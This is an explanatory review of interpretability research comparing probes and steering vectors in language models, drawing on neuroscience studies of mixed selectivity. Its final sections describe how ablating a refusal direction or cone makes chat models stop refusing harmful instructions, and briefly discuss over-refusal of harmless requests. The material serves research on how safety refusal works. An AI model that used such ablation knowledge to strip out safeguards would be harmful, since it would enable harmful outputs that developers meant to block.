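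In all six combinations, the predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.91 or higher across the 14 directions in the range. They were less accurate about the size of the steering effect. For sentiment in Qwen, the direction at 100τ had a predicted effect 1.19 times that of the difference in means, but the measured effect was 1.51 times as large. Some of g must therefore lie outside the difference in means. In Gemma, the predictions were mostly too low. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's difference in means that neither detects the concept nor steers it, which would also explain why that vector is such a poor probe.

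So the later layers seem to read truthfulness roughly along the class difference, without much of the noise cancelling that makes the best probe accurate. The mouse experiments in which a plain average matched behaviour better than a fitted decoder also suggest a crude readout, but neither result shows that crude readout is general.

The formula is a first-order approximation, and g changes with the prompt and the size of the push. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) studies the next term, the curvature of the effect, and finds that it also depends mainly on the layers after the push and much less on the behaviour the researcher wants.

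### Carrying probes and pushes between models

A filter is a set of weights and a pattern is a displacement, and the difference becomes practical when a researcher wants to move one of them to another model. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of models, using only neutral text. Suppose the map from model B to model A is M, so that a state in A is approximately Mx + b, where x is the state in B. A probe w from model A then gives the score

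w·(Mx + b) = (M′w)·x + a constant

The probe to use in B is therefore M′w, where the prime again means swapped rows and columns. A steering vector, like any other change in the state, goes through the map in the other direction, from A to B. When Sadeghi and Becker mapped probes into Gemma with the rule for steering vectors, the probes kept at most 17% of their above-chance performance.

With the right rule for each, probes transferred better than steering vectors. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while transferred difference-in-means vectors kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own vector. The probe's percentage was higher in 11 of 12 comparisons.

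This suggests that ways of reading a concept are more alike across models than ways of changing it, but the evidence is weak. Losses are hard to see when AUROC is close to 1. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65 to 79% of their performance and did better than the steering vectors in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts worse than neutral text, which may account for part of the steering loss. The 12 comparisons are far from independent because they involve only three models.

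### The same gap across 500 concepts

Sadeghi and Becker studied a few concepts closely. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 concepts but makes a cruder comparison. For each concept, Wu and colleagues fitted directions in two Gemma 2 models and scored how well they detected the concept in text and steered the model towards it. Another language model graded how well the steered replies included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and combined the grades into a score from 0 to 2.

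The difference in means and the linear probe tied on detection, with average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940. On steering, the difference in means scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098. (Both were far behind simply asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894.)

Wu and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into many learned directions, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. When they chose the latent that best detected each concept, instead of relying on existing labels, detection scores rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering scores fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

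Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation that fits the three vectors. Some latents respond to particular words in the input, and others raise the probability of particular words in the output, but few do both. The first kind is more common in early layers and the second in late ones. Keeping only latents with a measurable effect on the output gave steering scores two to three times those Wu and colleagues had reported. The gain was smaller against Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered scores, which rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

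But a single direction can be good at both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues trained one direction for both, and it scored 0.938 on detection and 0.543 on steering, more than twice the steering score of the difference in means. A hidden state has so many dimensions that many different directions can detect a concept almost equally well. Joint training favors directions that the later layers respond to, while ordinary probe training does not.

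### Which instruction the model will follow

The gap can be wide even when the variable is the model's own upcoming choice. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models contradictory instructions, one in the system prompt (where a developer sets the rules) and one from the user. For example, the system prompt might ask for an answer in JSON format and the user for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts.

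Its hidden states nevertheless contained information about which side it was about to take. A covariance-adjusted probe, close to the Fisher discriminant, predicted the outcome with 97% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes), compared with 81% for the difference in means. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 80%, which is a fairer baseline than chance (50%). The difference in means improved on that baseline by only 1 point, and the adjusted probe by 17.

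Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to make the model obey the system prompt in four of the conflicts. Without steering, it did so in 13.2% of usable replies. Steering along the covariance-adjusted direction, which separated the outcomes best, raised this only to 15.6% and also caused refusals and repetitive text. The best steering direction was the average of four logistic probes, one fitted to each conflict, which reached 53.0%. At a somewhat lower strength, no single probe exceeded 26%, while their average reached 39.5%, possibly because each probe also contains weights that cancel noise specific to its own conflict, and averaging dilutes those weights.

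Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the difference in means, so their study does not show that it would have done better. The direction that steered best was itself built from probes, so the result counts against choosing probes for steering by their accuracy, but not against steering with probes. The steering tests also covered only one model and formatting rules that a program could check. These checks were imperfect, and one steered reply passed the check for present tense because it had switched to the future tense.

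Other work has also found that decoding and steering can each succeed where the other fails. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports medical failures of language models that could be decoded but not corrected with a fixed steering vector. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), vectors made models perform a task with over 90% accuracy even though the model's own output layer translated those vectors into incoherent lists of words.

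### A push that followed the letter

In most of these studies, g is an explanation after the fact, but in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), Gao, Peng and colleagues measured it. They asked four models multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, with the options always labelled A, B and C in that order. They then computed differences in means, for example from "taboo" to "expected", using the hidden states just before the answer.

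The resulting pushes worked, but they could have favoured either the meaning "expected" or the letter C. To find out which, Gao and colleagues kept the pushes fixed and reassigned the letters. In one arrangement, the pushes still raised the preference for the old letter by 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale, compared with 4.63 under the original labels, but lowered the preference for the intended meaning by 0.33.

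They then computed the average gradient of the models' preference between letters, which is g for this output. Pushing along this gradient had 1.9 times the effect of a push of the same length along the difference in means, although the overlap between the two directions was only 0.33. They also split the difference in means into two parts. The first lay within the few directions to which the letter preference was most sensitive, and it kept 96.3% of the effect on the letters with only 15.4% of the squared length. The second part had the rest of the squared length but kept only 1.0% of the effect. First-order predictions correlated with the observed effects at 0.83 to 0.96.

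Nearly all of that steering vector therefore had no effect, and the part that worked acted on a mechanism that reads answer letters. This did not always happen. On a dataset of moral judgements about everyday actions, the effects of steering depended more on an answer's meaning than on its letter. But Gao and colleagues also tested published steering vectors for refusal in two Llama 2 models. The vectors clearly raised the score of the refusing option in multiple-choice questions, but did not detectably increase refusal when the models wrote their own replies.

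## Prefrontal neurons that respond to combinations of variables

In the examples so far, the effects of two variables on the same unit added up, as the signal and the heartbeat did in one electrode. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that helps animals plan and follow rules, respond to combinations of variables instead. One might fire for a picture only when the animal expects a particular kind of test. Neuroscientists call a unit's response to several variables mixed selectivity. A model that refuses for several reasons also responds to a combination of variables, but a decoder can sometimes read a combination that nothing in the network represents.

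### Exclusive-or

Suppose a and b are variables that can each be 0 or 1. A unit with activity 2a + b has linear mixed selectivity, because a adds the same amount whatever b is. A unit with activity ab has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because a affects its activity only when b is 1.

Nonlinear units let a linear decoder read things it otherwise could not. The standard example is the exclusive-or of a and b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. To read it from a and b alone, a linear decoder would need weights w and v and a threshold t such that

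- w > t and v > t, so that either variable alone counts as a yes
- 0 < t and w + v < t, so that neither or both count as a no.

The first line gives w + v > 2t. Since t is positive, w + v is also greater than t, which contradicts the second line. Adding more units like 2a + b would not help, because any weighted sum of them is still a weighted sum of a and b. But adding one unit that encodes the product ab is enough, because the exclusive-or equals a + b − 2ab.

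| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With only the first two units, the four conditions are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The third unit lifts one corner out of the plane. The four points then span three dimensions, so a flat surface can separate any group of them from the rest.

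Animals can learn tasks with this structure. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023), Kira, Safaai and colleagues trained mice to run down a virtual T-shaped maze with black or white walls and choose the arm whose walls had the same colour. The matching arm was sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so the mouse needed both the remembered colour and the visible layout to know where to turn. After two to four months of training, 17 mice chose correctly about 90% of the time. Neurons that responded to combinations of the remembered colour and the visible layout emerged during training, and the team found them across most of the back of the cortex, including the primary visual cortex. Their activity predicted the mouse's choice before correct turns but not before mistakes.

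### Twenty-four conditions in a memory task

The best-known evidence for nonlinear mixing is in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013), which analyses 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both objects and their order. In the recognition test, it then saw a second pair and reported whether the pairs matched. In the recall test, it saw three objects together and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. Trials of the same test were grouped in blocks, so the monkey knew which test to expect.

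Combining two tests, four first objects and three remaining second objects gives 24 conditions, which can be sorted into two groups in 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) ways. To measure the dimensionality of the activity, Rigotti and colleagues asked how many of these groupings a linear decoder could reproduce. If the 24 patterns of activity fill as many dimensions as they can, a decoder can reproduce all of them, and the number falls steeply as the number of dimensions decreases. Counting dimensions directly would be misleading, because noise alone spreads any set of patterns a little in every direction.

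Neurons that each followed only the test, the first object or the second object could fill at most 8 dimensions, however many neurons there were. Linear mixing would not raise that limit. The recorded activity came close to the maximum of 24, so much of the mixing had to be nonlinear. (The estimate involves some extrapolation, since the team enlarged the population with artificial neurons, made by relabelling the objects in recorded ones.)

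Rigotti and colleagues then altered the recorded activity to remove what they called classical selectivity. A neuron has classical selectivity for the type of test if its average firing rate across all the objects is higher for one test than for the other. With these differences removed from every neuron, a decoder could still tell which test the monkey was doing, and it did better with more neurons. The same was true for decoding the objects.

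A decoder can read a variable even when no neuron's average response changes with it. If every neuron has the same average response in both tests, so does every weighted sum of neurons. But a weighted sum could still be 0 for all 12 recall conditions, 1 for 11 of the recognition conditions and −11 for the last. Both averages would be 0, but a threshold of 0.5 would sort 23 of the 24 conditions correctly. This is possible only when the neurons respond to particular combinations of variables, so a search for single units whose average response changes with refusal could miss a good deal.

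Dimensionality also fell when the monkeys made mistakes in the recall test, although a decoder could still read which objects they had seen. The mixing weakened mainly in its nonlinear part. This and the mouse results fit the idea that the animals needed the combinations to answer correctly. But the monkey result is a correlation, and a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the fall in dimensionality.

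Mixed neurons may also have a purpose other than helping a decoder. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020), the benefit is resistance to noise. Suppose shapes are red or blue and square or triangular. With one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, a red square makes two neurons fire. Its pattern differs from a blue square's in two neurons, so the squared distance between them is 2. With one neuron for each combination, only one neuron fires, but the squared distance is still 2. The mixed code gets the same separation with half the activity. For K features and neurons that each respond to a combination of O of them, the ratio of squared distance to activity is 2O/K.

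An unmixed code needs 60 neurons to represent six features with ten values each, while a fully mixed code needs a million. Johnston and colleagues also report mixing in the brain where it does not help any linear decoding that the animal's behaviour would need. So finding mixed units does not show that the system uses the combination.

### The cost in generalisation

If every condition had its own unrelated pattern of activity, a decoder could learn any grouping of the conditions, but what it learned from some of them would not generalize to the others. Even the three units a, b and ab have this problem. Suppose a decoder for the exclusive-or is fitted by difference in means, using only cases where b = 0. In those cases the exclusive-or equals a and the third unit is silent, so the decoder reads only a. When b = 1, the exclusive-or is the opposite of a, so the decoder ranks the cases in reverse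 and its AUROC is 0. A decoder fitted to all four cases would be perfect.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call a variable "abstract" if a linear decoder fitted in some conditions can also read it in conditions left out of the fitting. Like the test on new cats and dogs, this cross-context test is harder than a test on new trials of familiar conditions, because a decoder can pass the latter by learning each condition separately.

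On each trial, the monkeys saw one of four pictures and either released a button or kept holding it. Only some correct responses earned a reward. After every 50 to 70 trials, the correct response and the reward for all four pictures changed without warning or any cue on the screen. The monkeys usually got the first picture after a switch wrong, but then did better than chance on pictures they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they must have inferred that the whole context had changed.

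Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Bernardi and colleagues tested decoders for these divisions in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. To test context, for example, they could fit a decoder on the rewarded conditions and score it on the unrewarded ones. All three areas represented several variables, including context, in a form that let decoders generalize to conditions they had not been fitted on. A linear decoder could also read many of the other divisions, so the activity was also high-dimensional.

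A slightly bent square shows how both can be true. Let the third unit carry ab at a reduced strength e, so the state is (a, b, e × ab). Raising a from 0 to 1 moves the state by (1, 0, 0) when b = 0 and by (1, 0, e) when b = 1. If e is small, these directions are similar, so a decoder for a passes the cross-context test. The exclusive-or is still readable, but the gap between its two classes is 1/√(2 + 4/e²), which is 0.41 for e = 1 and 0.24 for e = 0.5. The gap for a is 1. A smaller e makes the directions for a and b more consistent across contexts but makes the exclusive-or more sensitive to noise. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues found that a wide range of bends kept both properties.

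Learning can change the balance. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 376 prefrontal neurons as two macaques learned an exclusive-or rule from scratch. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still while a colour and then a shape appeared. A blue square or a green diamond led to a reward, and the other two combinations did not. As the monkeys learned, they increasingly looked away early when no reward was coming.

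At first, a decoder could read colour, shape and their exclusive-or from the neurons, which appeared to mix these variables at random. Over training, colour and shape became harder to decode, while the exclusive-or stayed about as easy. The width of the shape, which never affected the reward, also became harder to decode. When the team introduced new stimuli under the same rule, the activity reorganised so that one axis encoded the exclusive-or for both old and new stimuli.

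The fading of colour and shape may help with that. Suppose a population has one unit for the exclusive-or of a and b, and also carries a and b separately at strength c, so its state is (ca, cb, exclusive-or). The difference in means fitted where b = 0 is (c, 0, 1). When b = 1, this direction scores the case where the exclusive-or is 1 as 1, and the case where it is 0 as c². The ranking is correct only if c is below 1, meaning the separate variables are weaker than the combination. A population can therefore have a unit for exactly the right variable and still fail the cross-context test because it also carries a and b too strongly.

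*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) found a similar endpoint in the prefrontal neurons of monkeys comparing two numbers. The neurons first carried the numbers in detail, then a "same or different" decision that did not depend on which numbers they were. A decoder for the decision also worked on new pairs.

### Do neurons come in kinds?

Researchers also disagree about whether mixed neurons fall into groups. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) calls a population categorical if many of its neurons share the same mixture of variables, and category-free if the mixtures vary continuously from neuron to neuron.

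In 2014 Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland reported a category-free population in the parietal cortex of rats. The rats judged whether a series of flashes, clicks or both was fast or slow, and answered by choosing one of two ports. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) reports that few of the neurons followed only the choice or only the type of stimulus, but a linear decoder could easily read both from the population.

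Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in another part of the rat brain, the orbitofrontal cortex. A clustering method sorted the neurons into distinct groups, and each group's activity matched a single quantity in a model of the rats' decisions, such as confidence. Neurons that send output to the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, followed one of these quantities, the overall value of the choice. A neuron that follows confidence would look mixed to a researcher who described the task only in terms of stimuli and rewards, so part of this disagreement may be about which variables to test. Similarly, Wójcik and colleagues' neurons mix colour and shape nonlinearly, but each simply detects the exclusive-or of the two.

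Posani and colleagues examined this question across the whole mouse cortex, using more than 14,000 units from 43 regions. Regions differed in which variables their neurons responded to, but outside the primary sensory areas, the neurons within a region rarely fell into categories. Regions with more clustering had lower dimensionality. The rarity of categories favours Raposo's view for most of the cortex, at least in mice and for the one task they analysed.

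Vaccari and colleagues describe an intermediate case in recordings from the parietal cortex of a paralysed person who imagined or attempted movements. Different groups of neurons responded to the hand and the shoulder, but within each group the other variables, such as left or right, mixed at random. They also warn that a neuron that seems to respond to only one variable may prove to be mixed when tested more thoroughly. Similarly, a researcher who varies only the harmfulness of a language model's prompts can easily mistake a mixed neuron for a "harm neuron".

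### A toy refusal

A hypothetical toy model has two units. Unit h is 1 when a request is harmful, and unit m is 1 when a request is unclear because it lacks something the model needs. The model refuses if either unit is 1.

| Request | h | m | h + m | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and clear | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |
| Harmful and clear | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuses |
| Harmless and unclear | 0 | 1 | 1 | Refuses |
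| Harmful and unclear | 1 | 1 | 2 | Refuses |

A decoder that computes h + m and uses a threshold of 0.5 predicts refusal perfectly, but no unit represents refusal. Unlike exclusive-or, this rule doesn't need a nonlinear unit. Both h and m would pass the cross-context test, since each unit behaves the same way regardless of the other.

If a researcher has only clear requests, m is always 0. The difference in means between refused and answered requests is then (1, 0), so the resulting decoder reads only h and detects harm rather than refusal. It remains perfect on new clear requests. On harmless requests, however, it gives a score of 0 to both the unclear ones, which the model refuses, and the clear ones, which it answers, so its AUROC there is 0.5.

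If we add a third unit, r, that equals "h or m", the network has a unit that represents refusal. Among clear requests, the refused ones have the state (1, 0, 1) and the answered ones (0, 0, 0). The difference in means, (1, 0, 1), gives them scores of 2 and 0, so the natural threshold is the midpoint, 1. On harmless requests, the unclear ones now score 1 and the clear ones 0. The scores still rank every refused request above every answered one, for an AUROC of 1, but the refusals lie exactly on the old threshold, and a little noise would put about half of them on the wrong side.

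The result would be worse if the harm unit were twice as active, because the difference in means would be (2, 0, 1). Harmful requests would score 5 and the threshold would be 2.5, but unclear requests would still score 1. The decoder would miss every refusal of a harmless request despite an AUROC of 1. A cross-context test that reports AUROC therefore also needs a check with the threshold fixed in advance.

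Transfer also depends on the decoder. Among clear requests, h and r are always equal, so the data don't determine how much weight each should get. A decoder that put all its weight on r would transfer perfectly with the same threshold, while one that put it all on h would score at chance. A failed cross-context test is weak evidence that a shared variable is missing, because the decoder may have found something else that worked just as well in training. Training on several kinds of refusal at once would remove this ambiguity.

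Passing the test also wouldn't show that the model uses r, since the output could depend on h and m directly. With r present, the differences in means for the two pure kinds of refusal are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The refusal directions researchers have measured in real models also overlap without being identical.

### How mixed are a language model's units?

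In the toy model, each unit has one obvious meaning. Whether that is realistic depends on which units one looks at. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and interpretability researchers usually use "neuron" only for the MLP's internal units. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the hidden state.

For several years, most researchers thought these neurons were too mixed to interpret individually. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. Its example was a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts that interfere little with each other. On this view, researchers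 must first separate the concepts, typically with a sparse autoencoder.

Several studies in 2026 challenged this. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that describing a model's computation took no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). In October, Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped to find the early example that introduced superposition, in which an image model seemed to store a car feature across dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks this interpretation was wrong, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination.

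The essay estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. According to the essay, much of what looked like random packing is a neuron's job spreading to nearby things as the neuron learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata warns against reading much into the exact number.

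*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-authored, reports tests that depend less on judgement. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages where the neuron fires from random text. The paper acknowledges that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

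*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the hidden state as well as what makes it fire. In at most about 1% of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks mixed when judged only by what makes it fire, but it makes the same contribution in both cases.

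Critics mainly object that these results may not hold more widely. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A large model may thus consist of readable parts and still need hundreds of thousands of them at a time. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), stresses that how clean a neuron looks depends on the prompts researchers try, and that safety researchers care most about unexpected situations. Vaccari and colleagues have the same worry about neurons that nobody has tested enough.

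The strong claim that language models' neurons are arbitrary mixtures looks wrong on present evidence, but superposition may still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the hidden state, where the need for compression is greater. Probes usually read from the hidden state.

The entries a probe reads can be mixed even without superposition. Suppose two neurons, h and m, each respond to a single variable and write to a hidden state with two entries, using the fixed vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The hidden state is then (h + m, h − m), so both entries are mixed. A linear probe can still recover both signals, since half the sum of the entries is h and half their difference is m. The first entry perfectly predicts refusal in the toy model, so a researcher might call it the refusal unit, even though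 it is only the sum of two separate signals.

So even if every neuron responded to only one variable, refusal could still be several variables. In the toy model's first version, each unit responds to one variable, and none of those variables is refusal. Finding a unit that responds only to refusal would not show that refusal is one variable either, because the unit might only produce the apology that different refusals share, as the "John" neuron produces one name for two unrelated facts.

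Several clean neurons can also represent a concept together. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Single neurons therefore carry some information about harm, but a decoder that combines many of them can detect it better.

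Studying directions instead of single neurons does not remove the problem, because one direction can also do several jobs. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that made a language model do a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered well for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task. Hewitt built these vectors to behave this way, so ordinary steering vectors may be much simpler.

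## Safety refusal: one steering direction, several contributors

The idea that a single direction controls refusal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and computed differences in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions. In every model they found a direction that made the model refuse harmless instructions when they added it, and made it much less likely to refuse harmful ones when they removed it. In that sense the direction was sufficient and necessary for refusal.

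"Sufficient" and "necessary" have weaker meanings here than in logic. The direction is sufficient in the sense that adding it strongly enough makes the model refuse, whether or not the model normally refuses that way. It is necessary for refusing harmful instructions like the ones tested, but a model without it might still refuse for other reasons.

Because Arditi and colleagues sorted the prompts by harm, their "refusal direction" could reflect judged harm, the coming refusal or some of each.

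*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the experiment in a model performing several tasks and found that the direction for refusing harmful requests was much the same across tasks. But the hidden states of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused overlapped with those of requests it had not refused.

### How many directions control it?

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably control it. If that number is t, using more directions should improve control, or at least not worsen it, up to t, and make almost no difference beyond that. This must hold both for adding the directions to induce the behaviour and for ablating them to suppress it. An incoherent reply counts as a failure in both cases.

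The team compared two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For safety refusal, they used 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. For refusal "in general contexts", they used harmless questions, each paired with a refusal and a willing answer, both written on instruction. From each set they built subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions.

One direction was enough for safety refusal in both models, but five were not enough for refusal in general contexts. In Llama, adding directions stopped helping after about three, and ablating the directions did not suppress refusal in any of four test settings. In Qwen, ablation changed refusals but also made the replies less coherent.

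Part of this contrast may come from how the team built the subspaces. The safety directions come from the last token of a prompt, before the model has replied. The general directions come from the last token of a finished reply, where the hidden state may represent the reply's content instead of a decision to produce it. So the two dimensionalities, one and more than five, don't quite measure the same thing.

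Another of the team's experiments avoids this problem because it used the same vectors that controlled safety refusal. They ablated the safety subspace in a model instructed to refuse every request, and this did little to stop it refusing. The different result must therefore come from the kind of refusal. A model that refuses because it was instructed to doesn't seem to depend on the safety direction, even if its reply sounds like a safety refusal.

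### Why many directions can work

Wang and colleagues also found that three methods of choosing a single safety direction could work about equally well. The first averages the differences between the paired prompts. The second, singular value decomposition, finds the direction along which the differences are largest overall. The third, principal component analysis, subtracts the average difference and then finds the direction in which the differences vary most from pair to pair.

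Averaging the differences, singular value decomposition and principal component analysis can give very different directions. Suppose two pairs have differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and singular value decomposition gives the same horizontal direction. Principal component analysis first subtracts the average, which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so it gives a vertical direction. In Qwen, all three methods controlled safety refusal reliably, while in Llama only averaging and singular value decomposition did.

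If several distinct directions work equally well, the success of one cannot show that the model uses that one in particular. The refusal direction researchers found in each model may be only one of several.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by optimisation. Adding a direction had to produce refusals, and removing it had to weaken them while leaving replies to harmless requests nearly unchanged. They found cones of directions that met these conditions. A cone is a set of perpendicular directions plus every mixture of them with no negative weights. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as its dimension rose, especially in smaller models.

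A five-dimensional cone is compatible with a one-dimensional behaviour, as a toy example shows. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, and the later layers produce a refusal whenever the entries sum to more than 1.5. A harmless request gives the state (0, 0) and a harmful one gives (1, 1), so only the harmful request leads to refusal.

| Direction | Sum after adding 2 units to the harmless state | Sum after ablation from the harmful state |
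|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.80 | 0.04 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 2.83 | 0.00 |
| (0, 1) | 2.00 | 1.00 |

All four directions turn the harmless request into a refusal and stop the refusal of the harmful one. Every direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1) does the same, so these directions form a two-dimensional cone. Yet the later layers use only one number, the sum. Refusal in this toy model also has a steering dimensionality of one, because the diagonal direction alone gives the strongest control possible. Wang's and Wollschläger's results can therefore both be right.

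We also can't infer much about a behaviour's causes from the number of directions that steer it. In the toy example, one direction controls the behaviour completely, even though two separate entries contribute to it, and those entries could represent quite different things.

### Perpendicular but not independent

The axes of a cone can affect each other even though they are perpendicular, so they may not be separate mechanisms. Ablating one of two perpendicular directions leaves the other untouched at that layer. But if the next layer adds the first entry of the hidden state to the second, ablating the first entry will also reduce the second from then on. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and ablating either one changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

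They therefore proposed a stricter test, which counts two directions as "representationally independent" if ablating either one leaves the hidden state's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that passed this test and still influenced refusal. Each additional direction had less influence than those before it, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had more effect than removing one. Changing only the prompt, without intervening on the hidden state, could also reduce activity along one of these directions.

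Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. They acknowledge that they optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They had produced those replies by steering with the difference in means, so every direction was in effect trained to reproduce the results of that steering. Independence is good evidence of several contributors, but even a clear finding of independence would not show that their contributions stay separate. In the toy example, the two entries do not affect each other, but the later layers still add them up.

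### Judged harm and refusal

To identify the contributors, researchers need cases in which a model accepts harmful instructions or refuses harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of case with ordinary ones at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. A few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn lie between these two positions.

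At the end of the instruction, hidden states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. A harmful instruction that the model was about to accept lay closer to other harmful instructions than to harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, hidden states grouped by whether the model would refuse, and the same instruction lay closer to others that the model accepted. The team took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

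Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so the usual steering test could not distinguish the two directions. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues put the user's request inside a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Judging the request harmful should then lead the model to answer "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse should lead it to answer "No".

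| Request in the question | Answer without steering | Push | Typical answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Towards harmfulness | Certainly |
| Harmless | No | Towards refusal | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Away from harmfulness | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Towards refusal | No |

The last row is the most informative. If the refusal direction represented the model's judgment of harm, steering along it should make the model more certain that a harmful request is harmful. Instead, as Zhao and colleagues illustrate, the model switches its answer to "No". Steering seems to make negative words more likely, even when they amount to calling the request safe.

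That leaves open whether the refusal direction carries a decision to decline or only the vocabulary of refusal. In the discussion under the blog post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer. The team replied that the direction may act at a shallow level, by directly eliciting words that the model has learned to use for refusing. They expected that without the forced choice, some steered models would decline to answer and others would still say something like "No". The steering vector in the multiple-choice experiments of Gao and colleagues had a similar problem when it followed an answer's option letter instead of its meaning. The test still shows quite clearly that the harmfulness direction is something other than a readiness to refuse.

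The result holds better in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the test and found that the harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 23% at first, but in a stricter version that compared it with random pushes of the same length, it reversed none and moved the answers slightly towards "safe".

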